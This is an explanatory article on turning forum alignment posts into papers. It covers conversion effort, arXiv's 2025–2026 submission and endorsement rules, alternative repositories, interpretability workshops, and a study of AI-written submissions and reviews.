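Nanda advises using simple words, defining technical terms and keeping jargon for where it adds precision, much as a good forum editor would. His advice on structure is less familiar to forum authors. He says the abstract should begin with an uncontroversial sentence that tells readers which part of machine learning the paper is about, then name the problem, state the contribution, give the main evidence and explain why it matters. Because many people read no further than the abstract, he recommends, only half jokingly, splitting time about equally between the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else.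 He also thinks the introduction can repeat the abstract, though such repetition would look like padding in a forum post.

Conferences such as ICLR also require anonymous submissions. To submit *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* to ICLR, the authors had to certify that it contained no acknowledgements and no web address that could identify them. The forum post stayed online with Nanda's name at the top.

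Nanda later commented under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, but he gave most of the credit to his co-author, Chan. He found academic conventions tedious and was grateful that Chan had done almost all of the work of following them. Chan could presumably have improved a second forum post just as much, but without a conference to aim at, the two might never have done the work.

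### How long does conversion take?

Nanda gave no total for the grokking paper. Manheim and Rice did give figures for theirs, although only one comes from a time log.

Manheim's best-known post-to-paper conversion concerns Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Scott Garrabrant had posted a classification of the ways this can happen, and Manheim pushed to turn it into a paper. Manheim estimated that this took the two of them, and the people who helped edit and proofread, about 100 more hours in total. Some of that time went into LaTeX, diagrams and polish, and some into extending the classification to cover points where Manheim disagreed with the post.

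Rice thought the post on agent designs had taken perhaps less than 20 hours to write, not counting the reading and thinking Rice had already done for another project. Rice logged 89 hours turning it into a paper, and Manheim estimated that he spent another 20 to 60. The total was 109 to 149 hours, at least five times as long as the post took to write. Manheim had guessed 100 hours and was surprised.

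He thought much of the time was well spent, and that the extra writing, figures and citations were all valuable. He didn't think it was valuable to make the style more scholarly or to fight with LaTeX over margins and diagrams. He didn't say how many hours went to each kind of work.

Manheim and his colleagues skipped a good deal of this in a third project. They had spent between 1,000 and 3,000 hours modelling the risks from advanced AI and describing the work in a series of posts. Editing the posts into a report for arXiv cost a couple of thousand dollars, which Manheim put at a few dozen hours of work. They didn't use LaTeX, and their diagrams were screenshots. This was the biggest of the three projects, but it took the least work to convert, apparently because they mostly compiled and edited what they already had. An author who can't spare 100 hours could do the same if the posts are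 already thorough.

Another forum user suggested, as a rule of thumb, putting a post on arXiv only if its content took more than 300 hours to create. The user wanted to keep half-finished ideas from annoying arXiv's moderators, and warned that a first research project usually isn't good enough. The number looks too high as a prediction of what arXiv accepts. Rice and Manheim's paper took around 130 to 170 hours including the post, and Manheim put Garrabrant's original post at well under 300. But both drew on years of earlier thinking, and it's unclear whether the rule counts that time. A better test is whether a stranger could learn something from the work that they couldn't learn elsewhere.

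### What AI tools change

In 2022, forum users were still asking LessWrong's developers for a button to export posts as LaTeX files. One developer had nearly finished a PDF version before shelving it, and another user had written a short script to do the export. A language model can now do this conversion in minutes, which removes most of the work Manheim considered worthless and the job Nanda paid $200 for.

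Tools now help with the rest of the process too. In his 2025 advice, Nanda recommends language models for quick literature reviews, though he still thinks reading the papers yourself is much better. He also suggests giving a model your notes to summarise, or asking it for a first draft when you are stuck. He warns against copying that draft into the paper. It may be most useful for getting the author to start writing, out of annoyance at how bad it is.

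*Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (max-andr, 2026) turns the published advice of Nanda and three other researchers into a file of instructions for Anthropic's model Claude. The AI company Nous Research gives its agent paper-writing instructions that include a two-stage literature search. The agent first runs four to six searches from different angles, then searches again using the terms it found. The second stage should be especially useful to forum authors, who often don't know the academic terms for what they have been studying.

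Neither source includes figures for time saved, and nobody seems to have logged an AI-assisted conversion as Rice logged an unassisted one. The savings probably differ a lot between tasks. Repeating an experiment with another random starting point or a different clock size mostly means changing a setting and running the code again, so a coding agent could probably do many of the checks that Nanda needed co-authors for. Raffel's experiment, in which an agent wrote a plausible workshop submission, also suggests this. AI speeds up the search for citations too, but an author who hasn't read the cited papers can't safely say how the new work differs from them.

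Checking may even take longer now that an agent can easily produce thirty extra experiments, because somebody still has to notice that one network doesn't fit the explanation or that two numbers in an appendix are swapped.

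## How does a forum author get a preprint onto arXiv?

An author with a finished manuscript can submit it to arXiv in less than an hour if nothing goes wrong, but acceptance is less predictable. arXiv tightened its rules four times between October 2025 and October 2026, mainly because language models had made papers easy to write. The changes hurt authors who write conceptual papers much more than those who report experiments.

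### Account and category

The author first registers an arXiv account, preferably with a university or laboratory email address. According to arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, authors should submit their own work, and arXiv accepts third-party submissions only under limited conditions. Someone hired to turn forum posts into papers can therefore do the typesetting, but the author should normally submit the result. If a paper has several authors, one submits it and the others can claim it afterwards with a password.

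Next, the author picks a subject category. Most technical alignment work goes in computer science, whose categories include machine learning (cs.LG), artificial intelligence (cs.AI), and computers and society (cs.CY). In the comments on Brauner's 2022 post, one participant advised against putting deep learning work only in cs.AI and suggested cs.CY for philosophical pieces. Another, who had 28 papers on arXiv, recommended listing a paper in as few categories as possible, because the moderators of every listed category can examine it. Moderators can also move a paper to a different category.

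### Finding an endorser

An author new to a subject area usually needs an endorsement. arXiv recommends asking someone the author knows personally, such as a thesis adviser. An author who knows nobody suitable can open the arXiv page of a closely related paper, where a link at the bottom shows which of its authors can endorse. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the area, and arXiv counts only those submitted between three months and five years ago.

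The author sends the endorser a six-character code and, ideally, the draft. The endorser enters the code on a form and votes yes or no, and one yes is enough. arXiv says endorsers should know the author or see the paper, but needn't read it closely or check its correctness. It says they should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field. arXiv asks authors not to email large numbers of endorsers at once or keep asking the same one.

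Forum karma doesn't count toward an arXiv endorsement, but a record of posts can still help an author get one. Many alignment researchers who read LessWrong also publish on arXiv, and they are more likely to endorse someone whose posts they know than to endorse a stranger. Brauner offered to help forum authors with endorsements.

### Upload, moderation and appeal

If the paper is in LaTeX, arXiv requires the source files and rejects a PDF made from them. It accepts PDFs from other programs, and it accepted one forum user's Word document after the user formatted it to look like LaTeX. The author checks that the files compile, enters the title and abstract, and grants arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the paper.

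A preprint is harder to take back than a forum post because arXiv considers removing a public paper only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence. Manheim, who regretted posting his paper on dynamic safety envelopes, could correct it or mark it as withdrawn, but not remove it.

A paper submitted by 14:00 US Eastern time on a weekday generally appears at 20:00, and arXiv includes it in an email to researchers who follow the category. arXiv assigns the paper's identifier only when the paper appears (*Availability of submissions*), so an author can't publish a forum post with the final link before then.

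Automated checks or a moderator can put the paper on hold first. arXiv invites authors to ask about the delay after 48 hours, according to *Why is my submission on Hold?*, but the wait may be much longer. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers, which can make good papers wait days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

| | Endorsement | Moderation | Peer review |
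|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | One established arXiv author | Volunteers with advanced degrees in the field | Reviewers whom a journal or conference recruits |
| Main question | Does this author belong in the field? | Does this paper belong on arXiv? | Is the work sound, and good enough for the venue? |
| When | Before a first paper in a subject area | For every paper | For every paper sent to the venue |
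| Feedback to the author | None required | At most a brief reason | Written reports |

In practice, moderation is closer to peer review than the table shows. Moderators can decline a paper because it lacks originality or significance, or needs a lot of revision. They can even decline a paper that a journal has accepted.

An author can appeal a refusal through arXiv's support website by submitting a copy of the paper and an argument for reconsidering it. An author who wasn't told what was wrong with the paper has to guess which objection to answer. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, most appeals take up to two weeks, and arXiv gives no detailed feedback on the outcome. In unusual cases a section chair may review the procedure, but is highly unlikely to overrule a moderator about content. Sometimes arXiv won't consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper.

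### Which forum posts fail?

arXiv mostly wants complete research articles. In *Policies for specific content types*, it lists what it typically turns down, including opinion pieces, proposals for future research, workshop summaries, course projects, undergraduate research and very short work. That covers a lot of what people post on LessWrong. A research agenda is a proposal for future research, for example, and a quick note about one surprising result is probably too short. Explanatory posts have trouble too, because arXiv accepts lecture notes only if they contain new results.

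Good forum writing can fall outside these limits. arXiv refused a PDF version of Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI and gave no reason. Byrnes, who has a PhD, was reluctant to speculate but offered three possible explanations. The PDF had a single column and wasn't in LaTeX. Its tone was casual, with some funny pictures. It also combined several disciplines in an unusual way, without much mathematics.

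The first two would be easy to fix, and arXiv does ask for a professional, fairly neutral tone. The third is harder because the series introduces a subject as well as making an argument about it. arXiv accepts books, but only if they contain new results or review current research for professionals. Nanda's grokking post, which arXiv also refused, centred on an experiment that he could build a standard paper around. Byrnes would have had to choose one or two narrower claims and omit most of the series.

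arXiv accepts comments on papers already on the site, even if the comments aren't complete papers themselves, and the original authors may post a reply. A careful forum critique of an arXiv paper could qualify, but the critic would need to remove any passages copied from a referee's report, which arXiv doesn't allow. Byrnes's public review of the deception paper would have needed rewriting for that reason.

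### Why do some authors find it easy?

The author with 28 papers had never had a problem or delay and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit, but had never posted in computer science. Manheim's experience is more relevant to independent researchers because he had submitted papers without an affiliation. He had no trouble, even with one he later called "poorly researched garbage". His paper on Goodhart's law listed Garrabrant's affiliation with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but none for Manheim.

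Another participant said that moderators took weeks, gave no explanations and especially hated independent researchers who had no PhD or good affiliation. The participant also said that authors couldn't appeal, but arXiv's current rules allow appeals. Manheim suspected that the refused papers probably didn't belong on the Alignment Forum either. He guessed that arXiv would be unlikely to flag an alignment post with more than about 25 upvotes on the Alignment Forum or 100 on LessWrong.

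arXiv's refusals of Nanda and Byrnes count against that guess, since both pieces were well regarded on the forum. They also suggest that lack of credentials doesn't explain every refusal. Manheim's successful submissions had mostly been written and laid out as papers, while Nanda and Byrnes had submitted reformatted forum writing. That difference fits most of these cases, but it doesn't explain why arXiv refused Nanda's LaTeX version. Nobody in the discussion knew how many unaffiliated authors arXiv refuses, and people are more likely to write about a surprising refusal than about a paper that went through.

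Most of these reports also predate the recent rule changes, so a newcomer should not expect Manheim's luck.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to send proof of this. The rule doesn't cover ordinary research articles, and 404 Media corrected a report that had implied it did. Other subject areas can choose to adopt the same practice.

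arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and that language models had made them easy to produce. It presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing policy. Before then, as HKUST Library noted, moderators could accept such papers at their discretion. For authors the practical difference is large, because they can no longer hope that a moderator will find the argument interesting.

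Until 21 January 2026, a first-time author with an email address from a recognised university or research institution generally didn't need a personal endorsement. Newcomers now need an endorsement from an established author in the field even if they have such an address. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that people who had already posted in the same section of arXiv were exempt. Ralph Wijers, who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said that a large fraction of fraudulent submissions were AI-generated and that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

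In May 2026 Dietterich announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI output they evidently haven't checked. According to 404 Media, his examples included invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. He argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". Authors may still use AI tools, but arXiv requires them to disclose significant use. TechYes (2026) reported that a moderator must document the problem and a section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes a ban, and that authors can appeal.

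Dietterich also said that after the ban, an author's papers would need acceptance at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv would take them. Ars Technica (2026) described this requirement as permanent. But in July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift the restriction after three such papers. His account is later and more detailed, so it is probably the better guide to actual practice.

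Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale. The rule mostly catches careless authors, because an invented reference is fairly easy to prove by looking it up, while it is much harder to show that a plausible but wrong analysis came from unchecked AI output.

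Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. According to a summary on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not.

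Submissions to arXiv kept growing despite the limit, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The daily average rose by only about 1% from September, which is a day shorter. One month is too short to judge the rule, and the total doesn't show whether moderators received fewer bad papers.

### Does endorsement shut out outsiders?

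An independent researcher complained to arXiv about endorsement on 11 January 2026, ten days before the new rule took effect. In the complaint, published on the repository Zenodo as *Open Letter* (2026), the researcher argued that endorsement unfairly disadvantages some first-time authors. The researcher proposed that arXiv let people without an endorser submit papers provisionally, for review by its own staff or moderators.

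The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it kept no list of possible endorsers beyond what its website showed, then closed the request. The researcher argued that this breached US disability law. The published account includes the full correspondence but only the researcher's interpretation of that law.

The broader complaint is partly fair. arXiv tells authors to look for an endorser they know personally. A university student can usually ask a supervisor, but an independent researcher may have to write to strangers, who may not open the email, however good the work is. On the other hand, endorsement saves moderators from examining every newcomer's papers, and the proposed provisional route would give them that work back when they are already struggling to keep up. arXiv's general answer is that people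 who can't get endorsed can use their own websites or submit to journals.

The January change took a shortcut away from newcomers at universities. Unaffiliated authors could never use it, because they had no institutional address. But they may also be worse off now, because more people need endorsements and established authors presumably get more requests.

### What do the rules mean for three different authors?

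For an unaffiliated newcomer who has posted an experiment on a language model, the main new task is finding an endorser, since the rule on position papers doesn't apply. The best candidates are authors the paper cites, especially if they have already commented on the forum post. The newcomer should send a finished draft in a standard conference format, because it has to persuade the endorser and then the moderators.

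A rushed first attempt could make later submissions harder, because arXiv examines later papers more closely after a refusal, and two refusals use up a month's submissions. A ban would be worse, because a newcomer has little other published work to rely on. If a coding agent helped write the paper, the author needs to open every reference and check every number against the experiment's output.

A newcomer with a conceptual argument faces a much bigger obstacle in the peer review requirement. An endorsement shows that the author belongs in the field, but a position paper still has to be accepted elsewhere first, perhaps through one of the position paper tracks that some conferences now run. The announcement refers to journals and conferences, so acceptance at a workshop may well not be enough. Choosing cs.CY doesn't avoid the requirement, because it is part of computer science.

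This reverses the order Manheim recommended, which was to post a preprint and then decide whether to seek peer review. The rule might also have blocked some earlier preprints. Rice and Manheim's paper on agent designs mostly sets out other people's arguments, and a moderator today could easily class it as a review. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI could count as a position paper. An author can avoid the rule by adding a new theorem or experiment substantial enough to make the paper a research article, but for many arguments that would mean doing a different project.

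A fellow whose mentor already publishes on arXiv has the easiest path. If the mentor is a co-author, the mentor can submit the paper and the fellow needs no endorsement. Otherwise the mentor may be able to endorse the fellow if they have enough recent papers in the area. Even with one paper on arXiv, the fellow may still need an endorsement later. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, an author who has claimed a paper submitted by a co-author can qualify automatically, but only with an institutional email address, which many fellows don't have.

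Because of the monthly limit, a mentor with several fellows who all finish at the end of a programme can submit only two of their papers that month, so the other fellows should submit their own with the mentor's endorsement. The mentor also has reason to check the references, because arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible for a paper, and one fellow's invented citation could get the mentor suspended too. A fellow's position paper still needs peer review, regardless of the mentor's record.

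### What do authors lose by going elsewhere?

Byrnes put his refused series on OSF, the Open Science Framework, which hosts preprints and several specialised archives. One of these, SocArXiv, covers the social sciences. It accepts essays, reviews and critiques as well as original research, and aims to post papers within three days, according to its *Moderation Policy*. Moderators on OSF's archives can send authors feedback with a rejection, as OSF explains in *Submitting to a Moderated Preprint Service*. Some archives post papers immediately and moderate them afterwards.

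Zenodo, a general repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, accepts many kinds of research output and hosts the complaint about endorsement. PhilPapers, an index and archive for philosophy, was recommended by a participant in the 2022 discussion for its milder moderation. It suits arguments about agency or moral status better than experiments on language models. Universities often have their own repositories, but independent researchers generally can't use them. After the October 2025 rule, the Stanford Digital Repository invited the university's computer scientists to deposit their reviews and position papers there and immediately get a DOI, a permanent identifier for citations.

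All of these repositories give a paper a public date and a stable address that others can cite. But the paper won't appear in arXiv's daily emails or category listings, where machine learning researchers look for new work. Google Scholar may still find it, but less reliably. A listing on a repository with looser checks is also weaker evidence of quality than a listing on arXiv, which is itself weak evidence.

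How much an author loses depends on how they find readers. Byrnes thought OSF "seems fine", and he was already emailing neuroscientists about his work, so he could send them the link. An unknown author who hopes strangers will find the paper loses much of the benefit of a preprint.

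## What do workshops at the large conferences accept?

Workshops will consider a lot of forum writing that arXiv rejects. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML 2024, invited negative results, software, coding tutorials, position pieces and explanations of existing ideas as well as ordinary research papers. It accepted 93 of 143 submissions, or 65%. Two years later the workshop received 801 submissions, and its organisers often read an abstract three times and still couldn't work out what the claim was.

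### How does a topic get a workshop?

Researchers who want to run a NeurIPS workshop get three pages to describe their plan and two to describe themselves. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) asks them why the field needs the workshop now, how it differs from the hundreds NeurIPS has already held, and which speakers have agreed to come.

Conferences reject most workshop proposals, partly because they have too few rooms. ICLR (2026) based its number of workshops on the rooms available at its venue in Rio de Janeiro. NeurIPS (2026) spread its workshops across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta and still turned down more than three-quarters of the proposals.

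| Conference | Valid proposals | Accepted | Share accepted | Who read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% | 74 reviewers, at least three per proposal |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% | The two workshop chairs |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% | 353 reviewers, at least two per proposal |

ICML was the hardest to get into. It received 247 workshop proposals for 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) explain that they judged all the proposals themselves, without outside reviewers. They first removed proposals with some flaw, such as unconfirmed speakers or an off-topic theme. That left about 70, all of which they were confident would have made great workshops. They chose among these by comparing proposals on similar topics, and they admit that personal taste played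 a part. At least 60 of the original proposals had some variation on "agentic AI" in the title, and only a handful of those were accepted.

Authors therefore can't count on a workshop coming back. ICML tells proposers that a first or second edition has a better chance than a long-running series. For NeurIPS, Zamzmi and colleagues say that a workshop's history neither helps nor hurts its chances, though they want some new organisers each time. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop ran at NeurIPS in 2025 and for a third time at ICML in 2026, but it isn't on the NeurIPS 2026 list. An author turning an interpretability post into a paper that autumn needed a different workshop, perhaps *Interpretability as a Science* in Sydney or *Interpretability for Discovery* in Atlanta.

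### Which workshops suit alignment research?

In 2022 NeurIPS hosted an ML Safety Workshop, which took papers on robustness, monitoring and alignment and offered prizes for discussing existential risk. A workshop proposal that broad would probably be harder to get accepted now. ICML advises proposers that a topic like "AI Safety" interests many people but won't stand out, and recommends something narrower, like "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts".

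The safety workshops of 2026 are mostly narrower. Besides mechanistic interpretability, ICML chose workshops on technical AI governance, on how AI agents fail, and on pluralistic alignment, which is about building AI for people whose values differ. ICLR's workshop *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* covered interpretability, robustness and the safety of AI agents. The NeurIPS workshops, on 11 to 13 December, include one in Paris on language model security, one in Sydney on the safety of agents, and one in Atlanta on evaluations in which a model is the judge.

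NeurIPS warns that unofficial lists of its workshops are circulating online, so authors should check the conference's own list. They should also check a workshop's location before submitting, because each workshop takes place in only one of the conference's three cities.

Workshops offer alignment researchers more than their size suggests. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, an attendee's account, estimates that about half a dozen posters in the main programme, or 0.1% of the total, were specifically about AI safety. This was a rough impression, and the attendee warned that such a large conference was basically impossible to describe accurately. But the attendee found the workshops and side events much livelier for safety, and spent all of Sunday at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop.

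### What can authors send?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has been open to most kinds of forum post. In 2024 the organisers wanted negative results to be rigorous and explanations to cover important ideas that others had explained poorly. They suggested position pieces that discuss future uses of interpretability or clarify a confusing question, such as what researchers mean by a "feature" inside a network. They also welcomed models, datasets and software.

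The next year the organizers added replications and critiques. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), sent a day before the deadline, says they would consider inconclusive work if its authors were clear about its weaknesses, but would not accept papers that played down or left out significant limitations. This policy suits forum authors, who are already used to saying how confident they are.

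arXiv, by contrast, wants new results in lecture notes, and its computer science section takes position papers only after peer review. A workshop may thus be the first academic venue open to somebody whose best post explains an idea or argues for one. A research agenda is harder to place. The organisers didn't list agendas among the things they wanted, so an author would probably have to turn one into a position piece.

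An unconventional paper still has to satisfy the reviewers, who in 2024 judged originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop. An explanation of somebody else's idea is at a disadvantage on originality, so its author should say what readers have been getting wrong. Someone submitting a software tool should show interpretability researchers a difficult task that the tool makes easy, and compare the tool with existing libraries.

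Length is another obstacle. The 2024 workshop took short papers of up to 4 pages and long ones of up to 8. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) raised the limit for long papers to 9. According to the AI for Peace Workshop, ICLR has required all its workshops since 2025 to accept short papers of 3 to 5 pages. In 2024 authors could add unlimited references and appendices, but the organisers told reviewers they didn't have to read them. A long forum post like Nanda's on grokking would need drastic cuts, and any important control experiment would have to stay in the main text.

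Independent researchers may miss a workshop's deadline if they leave registration until the last day. Workshops at the large conferences generally take submissions through OpenReview, where a new account can take up to two weeks to clear moderation if the person has no institutional email address. In 2024 the workshop opened for submissions on 12 May, with a deadline of 29 May, and told authors without such an address to register by 14 May. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) warns that opening an account can take two weeks or more.

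### Can the same paper go elsewhere?

Most workshops allow a paper to be published at a conference or in a journal later, and all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival. The 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also accepted papers that were under review elsewhere or appearing at another non-archival workshop. It did not accept papers that a conference or journal had already published or accepted.

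The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organisers relaxed that last rule in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), which welcomed papers already accepted by ICML's main conference, along with unpublished work and papers under review at NeurIPS. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop (2025) gave new work double-blind review but checked papers from ICML's main conference only for relevance. NeurIPS's stricter guidance is that workshops are not the place for work already published at a machine learning conference.

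BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, is one of a few exceptions. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) allows accepted archival papers up to nine pages in their final version. The workshop also takes papers that have already appeared on arXiv, however long ago. The archival option could be a good choice for someone who wants a formal publication from a finished project, but a poor one for someone hoping to expand the project into a NeurIPS paper.

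Non-archival papers can still be public. NeurIPS lets each workshop's organisers decide whether to post accepted papers. The organisers of an interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2024 said in their *Call for Papers* that they would post accepted papers on OpenReview unless authors opted out. If arXiv won't take a position piece yet, its OpenReview page may be the best link the author can give people who want to cite it.

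### How do organisers review the papers?

Review takes about a month. The 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop gave decisions 25 days after its deadline, and the 2026 edition planned to take 35. For AI-Native Academia (2026), a NeurIPS workshop on how AI is changing peer review, submissions were due by 29 August and decisions by 29 September, the last date NeurIPS allowed. Workshops don't always follow the conference-wide dates. ICML asked its 2026 workshops to notify authors by 15 May, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had announced 12 June.

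Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers to recruit enough reviewers for every paper to get three reviews without anyone reviewing more than three papers. This requires at least as many reviewers as papers. That is manageable with the 143 submissions of 2024, but with 801 submissions the organisers have to recruit about 800 people in a narrow specialty. In 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited anyone who had written an interpretability paper to review, and asked first authors to volunteer but did not require them to.

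Workshop authors may get no chance to answer a reviewer's mistakes. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop told authors in advance that it would have no rebuttal phase. When Steven Byrnes misread a paper, the researchers who wrote it could correct him in public, but an author whose paper was misread by a reviewer at this workshop could not reply before the decision.

NeurIPS also bans organisers and people who have a personal conflict of interest with them, such as their PhD students and postdocs, from submitting to the organisers' own workshop. This presumably excludes a fellow whose mentor is on the organising team. Fellows should ask about this early, since their mentors may well be organising a workshop in their subfield.

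### What happens on the day?

Most accepted papers are presented as posters. The 2024 workshop had two one-hour poster sessions, an hour of longer talks, two half-hour slots for short "spotlight" talks, a panel and three invited talks. The organisers gave $1,000, $500 and $250 to the top three papers.

Authors need to register for ICML's workshops but don't have to pay for the main conference as well. ICML doesn't fund travel for workshop speakers and gives each workshop only five free registrations, which usually go to invited speakers. The NeurIPS attendee travelled for about 16 hours to their first in-person academic conference and caught two illnesses there.

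The trip gave the attendee useful feedback that a comment thread might not have, because readers who give up on a forum post rarely comment to explain where they got lost. The attendee had just joined Timaeus, a company whose work relies on a difficult mathematical theory of how models learn. Many people at the conference had heard of the theory, and several said they had read the online material and found it too hard. The attendee now hopes to write a gentler introduction.

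### Why did submissions grow so quickly?

Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), programme chairs of the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, report in *An Analysis of AI-Generated Content* that submissions to the workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, with only seven months between the last two editions. They calculate that two more doublings would bring it to about 3,200 submissions, close to the size of ICLR's main conference in 2022.

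Part of this is ordinary growth, since interpretability is a young and popular subfield. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the 2025 workshop drew over 600 people. Arditi and colleagues think AI tools are probably a large factor too, but they didn't try to measure how much each contributed.

Single-author papers account for more than a quarter of the growth in submissions. They rose from about 13 in 2024 (about 9% of submissions) to nearly 200 in 2026 (24%). First authors with at least two papers in the same edition also accounted for a larger share of submissions, up from about 6% in 2024 to 19% in 2026. One person was first author on six papers.

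The workshop had fewer organisers to handle the increase in submissions. NeurIPS listed twelve organisers for the 2025 workshop, but ICML introduced a limit of eight for 2026. That is about 27 submissions per organiser in 2025 and at least 100 in 2026.

ICML had allotted the workshop about 200 in-person poster places, enough for at most about a quarter of the 801 submissions. The organisers didn't want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they accepted the others that met their standard as virtual posters. The 2026 in-person share isn't directly comparable with 2024's 65%, which covers every accepted paper, because it leaves out the virtual posters.

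Before review, the organisers ran one automated check for abstracts that seemed heavily AI-written and another for invented references. One organiser then read every flagged paper. The organisers desk-rejected 59 submissions, about 7%, for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously invented references. They didn't reject any paper just for sounding like a language model.

### How much of the text did AI write?

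Arditi and colleagues later ran every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. They closely followed a method that NeurIPS (2026) had used to check submissions to its position paper track. Pangram splits a paper into chunks, which were 250 to 350 words long by default in the NeurIPS analysis, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags any chunk above 0.75, and a paper's score is the percentage of its chunks flagged.

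Papers that the workshop's reviewers and organisers rated higher tended to have less text that read as AI-written. Over 90% of spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. AI-writing scores rose through the lower tiers and were highest among rejected and desk-rejected papers. Papers that read as heavily AI-written had a much lower acceptance rate than those that read as human-written.

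The result for desk-rejected papers is partly circular, because the organisers used the same detector to find candidates for desk rejection. This circularity doesn't explain the difference between spotlights and ordinary posters. But the researchers didn't test whether AI writing caused the worse results. Weaker researchers may rely on AI more, or reviewers may dislike the style even when the experiments are good.

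Papers by solo authors and by people with several submissions scored higher than average. Independent researchers often work alone and may now attract suspicion for it. The NeurIPS position paper track normally allowed an appeal if a paper scored between 80% and 90%, but not if the author had submitted several solo papers and at least one had scored that high.

Reviewers were using language models too. Almost every review from 2024 appeared to be human-written. By 2026, the detector flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews and every chunk in 17% of them. The problem extends beyond workshops. Pangram judged 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 to be fully AI-written.

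### Do AI-written reviews favour AI-written papers?

Arditi and colleagues next compared the scores heavily AI-written papers received in the two kinds of review, leaving out papers and reviews the detector was unsure about. The average recommendation for these papers was 3.08 in reviews that appeared human-written and 3.82 in those that appeared AI-written.

The two groups of reviewers might have read different papers, so the researchers also found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received at least one review of each kind. The AI-written reviews gave these papers scores 1.38 points higher on average, and higher marks on all four component ratings.

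Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for paper quality, but not for differences between reviewers. Someone who asks a model to write the review may be in a hurry, know less about interpretability, or tend to score generously. Twenty-four papers is also a small sample. The gap is still large enough to affect decisions, since one review that is 1.38 points too high raises the average of three by nearly half a point.

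This may happen fairly often. If 17% of reviews were fully AI-written and organisers assigned them at random, about 43% of papers with three reviews would get at least one. Heavily AI-written papers still did worse overall, so the human reviewers and decision-makers caught many of them.

### What can't a text detector show?

Pangram detects a style of writing. Its score can't show whether an agent ran the experiments, whether the results are correct or whether the author understands them. If a researcher spends four months on an experiment and then asks a model to write it up because they are unsure of their English, the detector will probably flag most of the paper. Someone else could have an agent do the whole project in an afternoon, rewrite the text by hand and get a low score.

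According to NeurIPS, a score of 100% means that every chunk of a paper appears to contain some AI text, not that AI wrote every word. With the default chunks, 42.7% of the position papers scored at least 90%, but with chunks of about 100 words, only 12.7% did. The smaller chunks also gave lower scores to papers that ChatGPT had written, so they aren't simply more accurate. In a test of ten such papers, three fell below 90%.

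A paper written with some help from AI can still get a low score. In NeurIPS's tests on ten short passages, Pangram never flagged ordinary copy-editing by a model, or passages in which a model had written the last 20% or less.

False accusations seem to be rare. NeurIPS ran the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, held before ChatGPT came out, and none scored 50% or higher. Pangram says its own tests never confused fully human text with fully AI-generated text. The company sells the detector and gave Arditi and colleagues free access for their study, so its figures deserve some caution. A 2023 paper tested 14 detectors, not including Pangram, and found them unreliable, according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. A recent working paper found that Pangram and other commercial tools do far better, though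 people still disagree about using them.

Arditi and colleagues think AI assistance can help researchers find bugs, search the literature and write in a second language, and they don't want to ban it. They ask that authors know what is in their papers and can defend it. They had hoped to publish some of the high-scoring abstracts as examples, but nearly all the authors refused permission. To encourage more responsibility, they suggest naming every submission's authors after review, even if the paper is rejected. A commenter on their study instead proposed separate venues for heavily AI-assisted safety research, so that people could experiment with it without burdening the existing workshops.

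### What does acceptance tell a reader now?

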